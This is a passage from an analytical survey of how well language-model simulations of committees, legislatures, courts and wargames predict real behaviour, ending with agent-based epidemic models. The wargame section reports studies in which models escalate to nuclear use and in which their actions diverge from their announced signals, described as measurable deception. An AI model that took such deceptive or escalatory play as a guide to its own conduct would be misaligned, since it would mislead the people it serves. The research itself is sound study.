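Larooij and Törnberg suggest using these societies in the early stages of developing a theory, when researchers want ideas more than answers. Bin Tareaf similarly accepts them as a source of hypotheses about how an interaction begins, but not as predictions of how it develops or what an institution will change. The ministry could already use one this way. If simulated nurses keep telling each other that a second tax rise is coming, officials can ask real nurses whether they have heard the same, and deny the rumour if they have. The simulation only has to raise a possibility the officials had missed, and a wrong suggestion wastes only a few interviews.

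A simulated society needs to be more accurate when it is used to train a strategist. A program that compares thousands of announcements treats each simulated outcome as a forecast, and nobody can interview real nurses to check every one.

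## Simulated committees, courts and governments

A fuel tax also has to get through bodies that have rules. A parliamentary committee can amend the bill or refuse to put it to a vote, and a hauliers' union may need its executive's approval before it strikes. The decisions of such bodies depend on their procedures as well as their members' opinions.

Suppose five committee members want a tax of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 cents, and each votes for whichever option is closer to the rate they want. If anyone may propose an amendment, the committee ends up at 4 cents, because 4 beats every other rate in a head-to-head vote. Suppose instead that only the chair, who wants 8 cents, may make a proposal, and that rejecting it means no tax. The chair proposes 7. The members who want 4 and 6 prefer 7 to no tax, so it passes by three votes to two. The ministry therefore couldn't predict the rate just by polling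 the five members.

Researchers have to write all this into prompts or code, and public documents contain only part of it.

| What the institution adds | How a simulation includes it | Trace in public text |
|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | Ordinary code counts the votes | Full |
| Roles | The prompt names an office and its powers | Good |
| Precedent | Past decisions go into the prompt | Good |
| Agenda | One agent chooses what the others vote on | Partial: discarded proposals rarely appear |
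| Hierarchy | Leaders vote first, and the others see how | Partial: votes don't show who gave way |
| Answering to outsiders | Facts about voters, or a cost for dissent | Little: threats and promises are mostly private |
| Private information | Usually left out | Little |

Language models are trained on institutions' decisions and the speeches that justify them, but seldom on the bargaining that came before. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), publishes its staff forecasts and its policymakers' prepared statements only after five years. Members of the UN Security Council rework draft resolutions in closed consultations before they vote.

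### The Federal Reserve

Central banks are the best-documented case. The Fed's interest rate committee normally has twelve voting members and holds eight scheduled meetings a year. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) uses GPT-4o to simulate all the voting members in a four-stage meeting.

1. *Prepare.* Each agent receives the economic data available at the time, the last policy statement, regional reports, news, and a persona built from the real member's biography and speeches. It recommends a rate and gives its confidence.
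2. *Discuss.* Members describe the economy, junior ones first, and only then say which rate they favour. Agents revise their views as they listen, the confident ones less than the others.
3. *Propose.* The chair proposes a rate, and may change it if enough members object.
4. *Vote.* The proposal passes if fewer than half dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of its members' preferred rates.

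The researchers set the threshold for dissent to make simulated members dissent about as often as real ones have, so the overall rate of dissent is not a finding of the simulation.

The test covered 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, with the simulation reset to the real interest rate before each one. The Fed leaves the rate unchanged at about two meetings in three, so the simplest baseline is to predict no change every time. The table gives average errors in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

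| Meetings | Simulation | "No change" |
|---|---|---|
| All 218 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| The 74 that changed the rate | 12.8 | 37.0 |
| The 196 before GPT-4o's training cutoff | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| The 22 after the cutoff | 9.1 | 8.0 |

Kazinnik and Sinclair don't report the "no change" rule's errors separately for meetings before and after the cutoff, but those errors can be calculated from the Fed's record. Over the 22 meetings after the cutoff, the Fed cut the rate by a total of 175 basis points and never raised it, so the rule's average error was 175/22, or about 8.0 basis points per meeting.

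Kazinnik and Sinclair take the similar errors before and after the cutoff as a sign that the simulation doesn't rely on memory. The comparison with a forecast of "no change" is less reassuring, because the simulation did better only before the cutoff. Leakage could explain this, but so could a calmer period in which "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation also doesn't round its answers to quarter points, so it makes a small error whenever the Fed holds rates. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome GPT-4o could state from memory, which is better evidence against leakage.

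Few forecasts have been made in advance so far. On 10 April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded their simulation's forecasts of a cut at that month's meeting and a rise in June, but the Fed held both times. A corrected version got both right, but only in retrospect. In early July they ran a simulation of the coming meeting as the starting point for an experiment, and its committee settled on 3.81%, which counts as a rise by their definition. The real committee held at 3.50–3.75%, with three members voting for a rise, according to PCBB's *FOMC* (2026). It raised the rate in September, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*, so the simulation was one meeting early, the same kind of mistake it had made around earlier turning points. Human analysts correctly expected a hold in July in all 29 previews that Cooper (2026) collected in *MNI Fed Preview*.

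The simulation also predicted individual members poorly. In April, its version of Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, was among the members leaning towards lower rates. In July the real Kashkari voted for a rise, which many of Cooper's analysts had thought possible. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, had combined strict views on inflation with arguments for lower rates. An early version of the simulated Warsh favoured a cut and a later one a hold. The real Warsh's committee then raised rates unanimously. New data may explain much of this, but a persona built from speeches can't establish which of someone's conflicting views will decide their vote.

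A strategist would be more interested in how the committee responds to pressure. In one experiment, the President wants a rate one percentage point lower. If the President secretly controls the chair's proposal, the other members vote it down and the rate hardly moves. If the President campaigns publicly, the members' own preferences move about a tenth of the way toward the demanded rate, whether the demand is for a cut or a rise. In another experiment, filling four of the twelve seats with supporters of higher rates instead of lower ones changes the rate by 168 basis points over four meetings. Secret pressure fails largely because of the voting rule in the code. The effect of the public campaign depends on how GPT-4o reacts to a description of one, and there is no real experiment to compare it with.

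Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, pointed out in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that all the simulated members read the same documents, while real members follow different sources that shape their beliefs. Real committees also decide what to say about future rates, and with more than one issue to decide, there may be no median position for a vote to settle on. The simulation in the draft that Holm-Hadulla discussed was much less accurate without the reset before each meeting, which someone planning several moves ahead would have to do without.

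*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used three simulated members, each representing a type of policymaker, and correctly predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions at 15 of its 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. Always predicting "no change" would have been right for nine. But the system also received the probabilities that financial markets gave each outcome, and the paper doesn't compare it with simply picking the outcome markets considered most likely. Six of the 16 meetings, including all four with rate rises, came before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model may have seen those decisions in training.

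### Legislatures

A simulation of a parliament should predict votes better than the simple rule that members vote with their party. Li, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Political Actor Agent*, simulated 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each agent's profile held the member's biography, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. The agent considered its own judgement of a bill, its voters' wishes and its party leaders' position. Agents playing party leaders and other influential members voted first, and the rest saw those votes before casting their own.

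The system predicted about 92% of votes correctly, compared with 86.5% to 91.7% for the best earlier method, depending on how much training data that method had. Hiding the members' names and the bill numbers reduced accuracy by only one percentage point, so the model probably wasn't just recalling individual votes. But Li, Gong and Jiang don't report the accuracy of simply predicting that every member votes with their party, which might come close to 92%. They also don't separate votes before the model's training cutoff from later ones, and some of the data came from the 2021–2022 Congress.

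The best-controlled study of a legislature is *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025). It used 47 votes from 2024, all held after the stated cutoff of its main model, Llama 3. The model was given each member's personal details and the speeches of the political groups' representatives, with names and parties removed. The simulation achieved a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 means every prediction is right. Predicting that everyone votes in favour scored 0.666.

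Party accounted for most of the predictive performance here too. A smaller model given only a member's name and national party scored 0.722, almost as high as the 0.728 it scored with the full description. Kreutner and colleagues don't test the rule that members vote with their group, which would require knowing each group's position in advance. Their simulation predicted that position correctly 86% of the time, and most of its mistakes were on the far left and right.

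The model almost never predicted an abstention, although about 6% of real votes were abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues suspect this is partly because simulated members face no consequences. A real member whose national party disagrees with the European group risks losing either influence in the group or a place on the party's list at the next election, and can abstain to avoid taking a side.

They also replaced the speeches with versions arguing the opposite side. The score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, because centrists mostly voted as before. Simulated members of the far left and far right changed their votes much more often. A ministry that tested its arguments on this simulated parliament might conclude that its most radical opponents were the easiest to win over.

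Simulated debates are harder to score than votes. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) staged debates of the Senate Intelligence Committee, partly to look for ways to encourage the two parties to cooperate. The real committee does much of its work in closed session, so there is little public record to compare the simulated debates with.

### The UN Security Council

A high score for predicting votes in the UN Security Council could be misleading. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNBench, a set of tests built from the Council's records for 1994 to 2024. In one test, a model reads a draft resolution and votes as a given country. Of the 17,430 recorded votes, 17,020 were in favour, so a program that always votes yes would be right 98% of the time.

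Liang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is a model's average accuracy across yes votes, no votes and abstentions, with each category weighted equally. A model that always answers yes scores one third. GPT-4o scored 0.82, but the data contain only 16 votes against. Half of those were used in the test, so about eight votes determine a third of the score.

Predicting whether a draft would pass was harder. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 0.68, where giving the same answer every time scores 0.5. It did better at finding allies, picking a country's actual co-sponsor from five candidates 46% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, nearly all of these events came before its training cutoff, and the main results don't separate out the few later ones.

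### The Supreme Court

Research on the US Supreme Court has mostly forecast its decisions directly instead of simulating the justices. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) used a statistical model and only information available before each decision. The model correctly predicted 69.7% of case outcomes and 70.9% of justices' votes from 1953 to 2013. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) reports that models based on what was said in court predicted 73% of votes. Neither method used a language model that could have read about the outcomes. By comparison, always predicting that the side bringing the appeal will win is right about 60% of the time.

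*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 32 models to rule as an unnamed Supreme Court judge and compared their rulings with justices' votes on 1,444 cases. The models' positions were closer together than the justices'. Anyone who builds nine justices from one model will have to create most of the disagreement through the personas.

Simulated justices also have to disagree in the right pattern, forming the same voting blocs as the real ones. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) found that colleagues' votes and the court's record help predict a justice's vote, even without information about the case. A simulation could predict each justice's votes as accurately as another simulation does and still get the blocs wrong, which matters because blocs decide close cases.

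### Does simulating the discussion help?

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested this by removing the discussion and combining the members' initial opinions. The average error fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 basis points. A standard mathematical model of committee voting, applied to the same opinions, had an error of 7.5. An earlier draft, which Holm-Hadulla discussed in March 2026, had instead reported that discussion reduced the error by 29% compared with this voting model. The later version covers almost the same meetings, so the earlier advantage probably depended on details of the simulation.

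What discussion did change was agreement. Without the round on the economy, or without the chair's opening summary, dissent rose by roughly 40%.

All these versions still use simulated members. A stricter test would give a model the same documents, ask it directly what the committee will decide, and compare its accuracy with the simulation's. None of these studies reports such a test. Hou and colleagues say that their agents beat models relying only on what they learned in training, but those models lacked the current data as well as the discussion. In Vivalt's study of economics experiments, strong models forecast well without playing a role, so direct forecasting may well be as accurate here.

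A ministry might still want the simulated discussion, because a forecast alone doesn't show which committee member to approach or what to offer. But the Fed simulation predicts rates equally well with and without discussion, so its accuracy is no evidence that the discussion is realistic. To check its realism, researchers would have to compare the simulated discussion with records of real meetings and see whether the same members change their minds for the same reasons.

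### Routine decisions and rare breaks

Institutions tend to act as they have before. Committees prefer small steps, parties keep their members voting together, and sponsors usually avoid calling a vote on a resolution they expect to lose. Past decisions therefore help predict the next ordinary one much better than they predict a break with habit, which may depend on a sudden shock or a private bargain.

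In most of its largest errors, the Fed simulation predicted a more normal decision than the one the Fed made. At four meetings in 2022 the Fed raised rates by 75 basis points, but the simulation predicted rises of less than 40. In September 2024 it predicted almost no change, and the Fed cut by 50. In March 2020 it predicted a cut of about 35, and the Fed made an emergency cut of 100. A ministry can plan for an ordinary committee vote without a simulation, but it most needs a warning when its own party is about to revolt. A simulator that leans towards the usual outcome is likely to understate that risk.

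The number of independent test cases is also small. The European study's 27,770 individual votes concern only 47 proposals, and members of the same party tend to vote together. If the model misinterprets one proposal, it may get hundreds of votes wrong. Hou and colleagues got 15 of 16 meetings right, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

Kazinnik and Sinclair now plan to publish a frozen forecast in the week before each meeting, next to prediction market odds. This prevents leakage, but the evidence will build up slowly. If the Fed keeps changing rates at about a third of its meetings, collecting 30 changes will take about eleven years, and by then both the model and most of the committee will have been replaced.

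## Wargames played by language models

A military crisis, unlike a committee, has no set procedure for a programmer to copy. Either side can act at any time, and the two may not even agree on what the dispute is about. Armed forces rehearse such situations with wargames. In the *Kriegsspiel* of the 1820s, officers moved units on a map, and tables and dice determined which units survived. By the 1870s many umpires used their own judgement instead because the tables were too slow, as Epstein recounts in *Thumb on the scale* (2026).

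Governments use wargames to try out military plans, weapons purchases and foreign policy against a thinking opponent. They rarely treat the result as a forecast. The players are officers or academics standing in for leaders they may never have met, and bringing them together is expensive, so organisers may run a scenario only once. The referee, who rules on each move, also strongly influences the outcome. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, calls the referee the dominant player and thinks the players' reasons are worth more than their decisions. In a survey that Epstein helped to write, 16 specialists in crisis exercises agreed that clear objectives and a good debriefing are important, but did not call fidelity essential. A game can be useful even if the real war would go quite differently, for example by revealing that nobody had planned for a blocked port.

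When language models replay a scenario hundreds of times, readers may mistake the frequency of each outcome for its real-world probability. Few people would infer probabilities from a single afternoon's play by officers.

### How a game between language models works

Many later experiments resemble the five-part design in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

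1. *Country briefs.* Eight copies of one model each receive a description of a fictional country, including its history, its aims and figures such as its military capacity. Some countries want to change the world order and others want to keep it. The prompt says that their actions will have real consequences and doesn't mention a simulation.
2. *A menu.* Each country picks from 27 actions, which range from disarmament and trade deals to cyberattacks and a full nuclear strike. It can take up to three actions a turn and send any number of messages.
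3. *Turns.* A game lasts 14 simulated days. Each day the countries write down their private reasoning, then choose, and the software reveals all the choices at once.
4. *A referee.* Ordinary code adjusts the figures by fixed amounts, and a separate language model writes a summary of what the day's actions have led to.
5. *Memory.* The next day's prompt contains the past actions and the referee's summaries.

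The referee can change the outcome of a wargame even when the players make the same moves. Wargamers distinguish three methods of refereeing: rigid, where fixed rules decide each outcome; semi-rigid, where the referee may adjust the result the rules give; and free, where the referee decides. Epstein compared these methods on 378 moves from nine games, keeping the players' moves and the dice rolls the same. When a language model refereed the same moves a second time, it changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14% to 16% under the free one. At a rate of 15%, a game that depends on eight rulings would keep all eight on a rerun only about a quarter of the time (0.85⁸). A consistent referee may still be wrong, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were right.

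### Escalation in the first experiments

Rivera and colleagues ran this game ten times for each combination of five models and three opening situations. They scored every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they are, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The table shows the results for the neutral opening, in which nobody has attacked anyone.

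| | Average escalation score per country and day | Nuclear share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 0.20% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 0.21% |

All five models escalated at the start, none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, and military capacity rose in every condition. Escalation scores sometimes jumped by half in a single day with no recognisable pattern. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, justified one nuclear strike by writing "We have it! Let's use it."

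The scores need careful reading because one act of posturing cancels two acts of de-escalation, so a country that makes a peace offer and holds a military exercise on the same day may count as escalating. GPT-4 took no violent actions in the neutral games, and its published action counts imply that well over half of its score came from posturing. Rivera and colleagues had no human players, though they note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious.

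In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise a US president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulate such teams in 80 games. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, teams decided how far to rely on a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, they had to respond after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members.

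GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the stronger models matched the experts less well. "About as often" is a loose standard because, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a difference of 15 percentage points can easily go undetected.

The models simulated the players' discussions less well than their choices. Players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when prompted to argue. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change any model's choices, so a strategist could not use such a simulation to learn how a rival would act under a more aggressive leader.

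### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a longer and more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army.

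In each turn a model assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement, then forecasts the opponent's next action. It then announces a *signal*, which is what it says it will do, and chooses an *action*, which may be different. Neither side sees the other's choice until both have decided. The 30 possible actions are described in words, and the software gives each a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Each side sees the other's signals and actions from the last five turns, and major betrayals stay in memory for longer. A nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming something more extreme, and only the side that took it knows that this was an accident.

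Separating signals from actions made deception measurable. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than its signals once the conflict turned nuclear. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time at any level. GPT-5.2 was the most reliable, and in games without a deadline its opponents learned that they could pressure it safely.

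Having a deadline changed which side won. Four of the seven scenarios ended at a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th, and the side holding more territory at that point won. The other three could run for 40 turns.

| Games won against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

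When games had a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, a level between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched several nuclear strikes on the 19th. In another, it was trailing on the last turn and used a nuclear weapon, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

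At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Nuclear threats and strikes made opponents back down only about a quarter of the time.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model ever chose one, even when losing, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

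### Governments, models or the rules of the game

The game's rules are a simpler explanation. In each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins outright. A concession therefore loses ground unless the opponent concedes even more, and the rules don't reward a settlement. They also favour crossing the nuclear threshold, because a threat against cities counts for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until someone has used a tactical weapon, after which it counts in full. The models never saw the hidden values, but they saw the territory shift after every turn.

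The same reasoning applies to deadlines. A side that is behind on the last turn loses unless it gains ground, and the other side has no later turn in which to retaliate. GPT-5.2's late strikes may therefore be good play more than a change of character. The scenario texts also encourage such strikes. One with a deadline includes the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the content of those scenarios. If the ministry wrote its dispute with the hauliers so that the tougher side gained more territory and a winner was declared on day 20, it should expect a simulated blockade on day 19, whatever real hauliers would do.

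But the rules can't explain every difference between games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario under the same rules, the game reached a threat against cities and ended in 16 turns. The difference must come from the models or from chance, which can't be ruled out because most pairs played each scenario only once.

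Other researchers have instead kept the model the same and changed the game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replayed Rivera and colleagues' neutral opening with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to be hard to restrain. They changed either the temperature, which controls how random the output is, or a few dozen words of the prompt.

| | Average escalation score | Change |
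|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | not given | −8% |
| Model asked to weigh its aims against unintended reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since a user without technical training can make these changes for free. That conclusion is reasonable if the model is an adviser and the worry is reckless advice, although they tested only one model, with ten runs per version. The result is more worrying when the model simulates an adversary. If fifty words in a prompt can halve a rival's aggression, the person who writes the prompt is choosing how aggressive the rival will be, and a lower aggression score doesn't make the simulation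 more realistic.

The choice of answers a game offers has a similar effect. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In a smaller check, they added the option "None of the above". Models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, where the original options were only cooperation or refusal. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Much of diplomacy consists of conditional offers, so a game that leaves them out will make any player look more stubborn.

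Reported rates of nuclear use also depend on whether researchers count single answers or whole games. Models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation answers and in 95% of Payne's games. But Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, and a 2% chance at each decision would produce nuclear use in nearly half of all games (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap could come from differences in the models, rules or scenarios.

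None of these comparisons includes a government. The closest available comparison is with people playing the same game, and the newest evidence there is discouraging. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of options that American MBA students had received in four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. In the first round the models picked the students' option between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round, which followed from the results of the first, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each menu had three to six options, so random guessing would be right 17% to 33% of the time, and the models' second-round choices predicted the students' little better than chance, if at all.

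This result counts less against the models because it rests on only 63 human decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and because two groups of students playing the same country might not agree with each other very often either. Agreement was highest for the wildfire, where the players mostly had to cooperate, and lowest for the Arctic. But the human players were MBA students, not foreign ministry officials, so even a perfect match would have shown only that models can play like students.

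At present, the results of these games therefore reflect the models and the rules, in proportions that vary by experiment. They are good evidence of how a particular model might behave if someone asked it for advice in a similar format, but weak evidence of how Beijing or Moscow would behave.

### People are sensitive to wording too

Critics often point out that the results change easily. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a strike guaranteed victory. When the side it was advising was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%. GPT-5.2 recommended a strike in at least 93% of runs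 in every language and situation, although it had shown restraint in Payne's games without a deadline.

Defenders of the method can answer that human players are no less sensitive to framing, so this sensitivity alone shouldn't disqualify a model. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a deadly disease. When the description counted the lives saved, 72% chose the safe programme, but when it counted the deaths, only 22% did. Payne's finding that a deadline makes a losing side gamble also seems to match how real leaders behave.

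A simulated government should respond to a deadline if a real one would, but the model must also change its behaviour under the same conditions and by the same amount as people do. Simulations of voters have to pass the same test. Lamparth and colleagues came closest to running it when they varied three features of their scenario. China's attitude affected the experts' choices, while the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 differed only in reacting to the crew's training. This is encouraging, but two of the three matches are findings of no effect, and a sample of 48 teams could easily miss a real one.

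In other respects, models and people respond to different things. The models did not respond to the difference between pacifists and sociopaths, which would surely matter among people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares models with people in a simulated race to develop AI, reports that presenting the same game in a different but equivalent form, which should not matter, can change a model's later actions. It also warns that a model can state the rules correctly and still fail to keep track of the game.

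Averaged over Jensen and colleagues' eight models, 31% of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since some states do threaten early nuclear use, or it may reflect how English-language writers describe North Korea. No one can tell which without answers from people who know these governments, and Jensen and colleagues are careful not to call the difference a bias. Touchent's result raises a related problem, because anyone simulating a foreign cabinet has to choose the language it deliberates in.

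Randomness is easier to deal with than framing. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single game therefore provides almost no evidence, but averaging over many runs solves that problem. Averaging can't remove the effect of a deadline, a menu of options or the language of the prompt, because these affect every run alike. An analyst has to vary them and see which conclusions hold. The ranking of the players in Payne's tournament, for example, did not hold when the framing changed.

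Sensitivity to framing is a reason not to quote the frequencies of outcomes in these games as forecasts until someone has shown that people are sensitive to the same things, but it is not a reason to reject the games.

### What defence bodies have bought

Replacing wargame players with machines is an old idea in defence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of early American attempts to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use.

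The CIA's work with In-Q-Tel on Snow Globe shows that intelligence agencies are trying language models in wargames, and the US military has gone further. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the American contracts and clearances that were public by July 2025. The most relevant is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It uses language models to draft operational plans and wargame them automatically under human oversight, first for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted in 2024, suggests courses of action and analyses adversaries. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for agent systems to help with planning and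 other tasks.

Drinkall's entries record what each system is for. A buyer would also want to know how often its simulated adversary does what a real one would, and general tests of models can answer only part of that. In Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, the average number of strikes on civilian targets per game ranged from 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 for Llama 3.1, so the choice of model alone can change what a planning system recommends. Scale AI, which helped build Thunderforge, employs four of the nuclear benchmark's seven authors, but the benchmark covers eight general-purpose models, not Thunderforge. Its authors advise separate, independent tests of any system in use, because instructions, documents and tools can all change how a model behaves.

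For an automated wargame, such a test could borrow from the Taiwan Strait experiment. Several teams of officers and several runs of the system would play the same scenarios, with the same changes to deadlines, menus and briefs. The variation among the human teams would show how much agreement to expect, and the changes would show whether the system responds to the same things as the officers. The test still wouldn't show how closely the officers resemble the foreign leaders they are playing, a limitation wargames have had for two hundred years.

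## How well older agent-based models predicted epidemics and economies

Researchers built agent-based models of epidemics and economies, with hand-written rules, long before language models existed. These models are the longest test so far of whether simulating people can forecast a society. Researchers can check them repeatedly, because new figures on epidemics and economies come out every week or every quarter. Wargames have produced few forecasts that anyone can check, since most of the wars they rehearse never happen.

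### Schelling's segregation model

The economist Thomas Schelling published one of the simplest agent-based models in 1971. Red and green families are placed at random on a large chessboard with some empty squares. A family stays put if at least 30% of its neighbours share its colour, and otherwise moves to an empty square. At the start, about half of a typical family's neighbours share its colour, so few families want to move. But each move changes two neighbourhoods and may make other families want to move. When no family wants to move any more, about 70% of a typical family's neighbours share its colour, more than twice the share it required.

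The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to divide a city, but not that they divided any particular one. Differences in income or landlords who turn some tenants away could produce a similar map. A mayor would need to know the cause, because a rent subsidy might help in one case and do nothing in another.

To forecast with such a model, researchers have to replace the chessboard with data about a real place and choose rules that match how its people behave. They have tried this most thoroughly for epidemics.

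### The Imperial College model

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which became known as Report 9. It examined how Britain and the United States could respond to Covid-19, using a model adapted from one built for planning against influenza. The team used census data to decide where simulated people lived and with whom, and other data to assign them to schools and workplaces of realistic sizes, at realistic commuting distances. In the model, roughly a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third in the wider community.

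The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, a quantity called R₀, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die. The model predicted that if nobody did anything, 81% of people would catch the virus, 510,000 would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, and demand for intensive care beds would peak at more than 30 times the supply.

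Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the headline figure for Britain, since multiplying 65 million people by 81% and by 0.9% gives about 470,000 deaths. The detailed population mattered more for comparing measures. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 apart from others for a few months cut total deaths by 49%. Surprisingly, when school and university closures were added to these measures, the total reduction was only 29%.

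In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran the model to find out why. Closing schools suppressed the first wave, which left many young people without immunity when schools reopened. The virus then spread among them and reached older people after the measures protecting them had ended. The result assumes that the measures end on schedule and that no vaccine arrives. It is still a good example of what a simulation can add, because few people would have worked it out without one.

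### Why nobody can score the 510,000

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in Britain if governments and individuals did nothing, a scenario it called unlikely. Britain locked down a week after the report appeared, so critics who later called the projection a failed forecast were wrong to compare it with the actual death toll.

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, P(deaths). A scenario gives the probability of an outcome if certain assumptions hold, P(deaths | assumptions). The two are connected by

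P(deaths) = Σ P(assumptions) × P(deaths | assumptions),

where the sum covers every set of assumptions that might come true. Report 9 supplied only the last term. Official users of such models have since tried to keep the two apart, for instance in the 2025 guidance *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*. Imperial College London (2020) had also modelled a "reasonable worst case" in a paper of 2 March, and the published version carries a note that its results are for planning and are not a forecast.

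Scenarios are the right kind of output for a strategist. The ministry planning a fuel tax wants to know what would happen if it sent a leaflet and what would happen if it offered a rebate, not which it will probably choose. But scenarios are harder to check than forecasts, because at most one of them can happen and often none does.

The scenarios closest to what Britain did combined four measures: isolation of the sick, household quarantine, distancing by the whole population, and closure of schools and universities. Rice and colleagues point out that even these scenarios did not include the lockdown that followed. Report 9 put total deaths with all four measures as high as 48,000 if R₀ was 2.6 and the strictest measures began only when new intensive care cases reached 400 a week. With an R₀ of 2.4 and a threshold of 60 cases, the figure was 8,700. By the end of that summer, the UK had recorded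 more than 40,000 deaths, and further waves followed.

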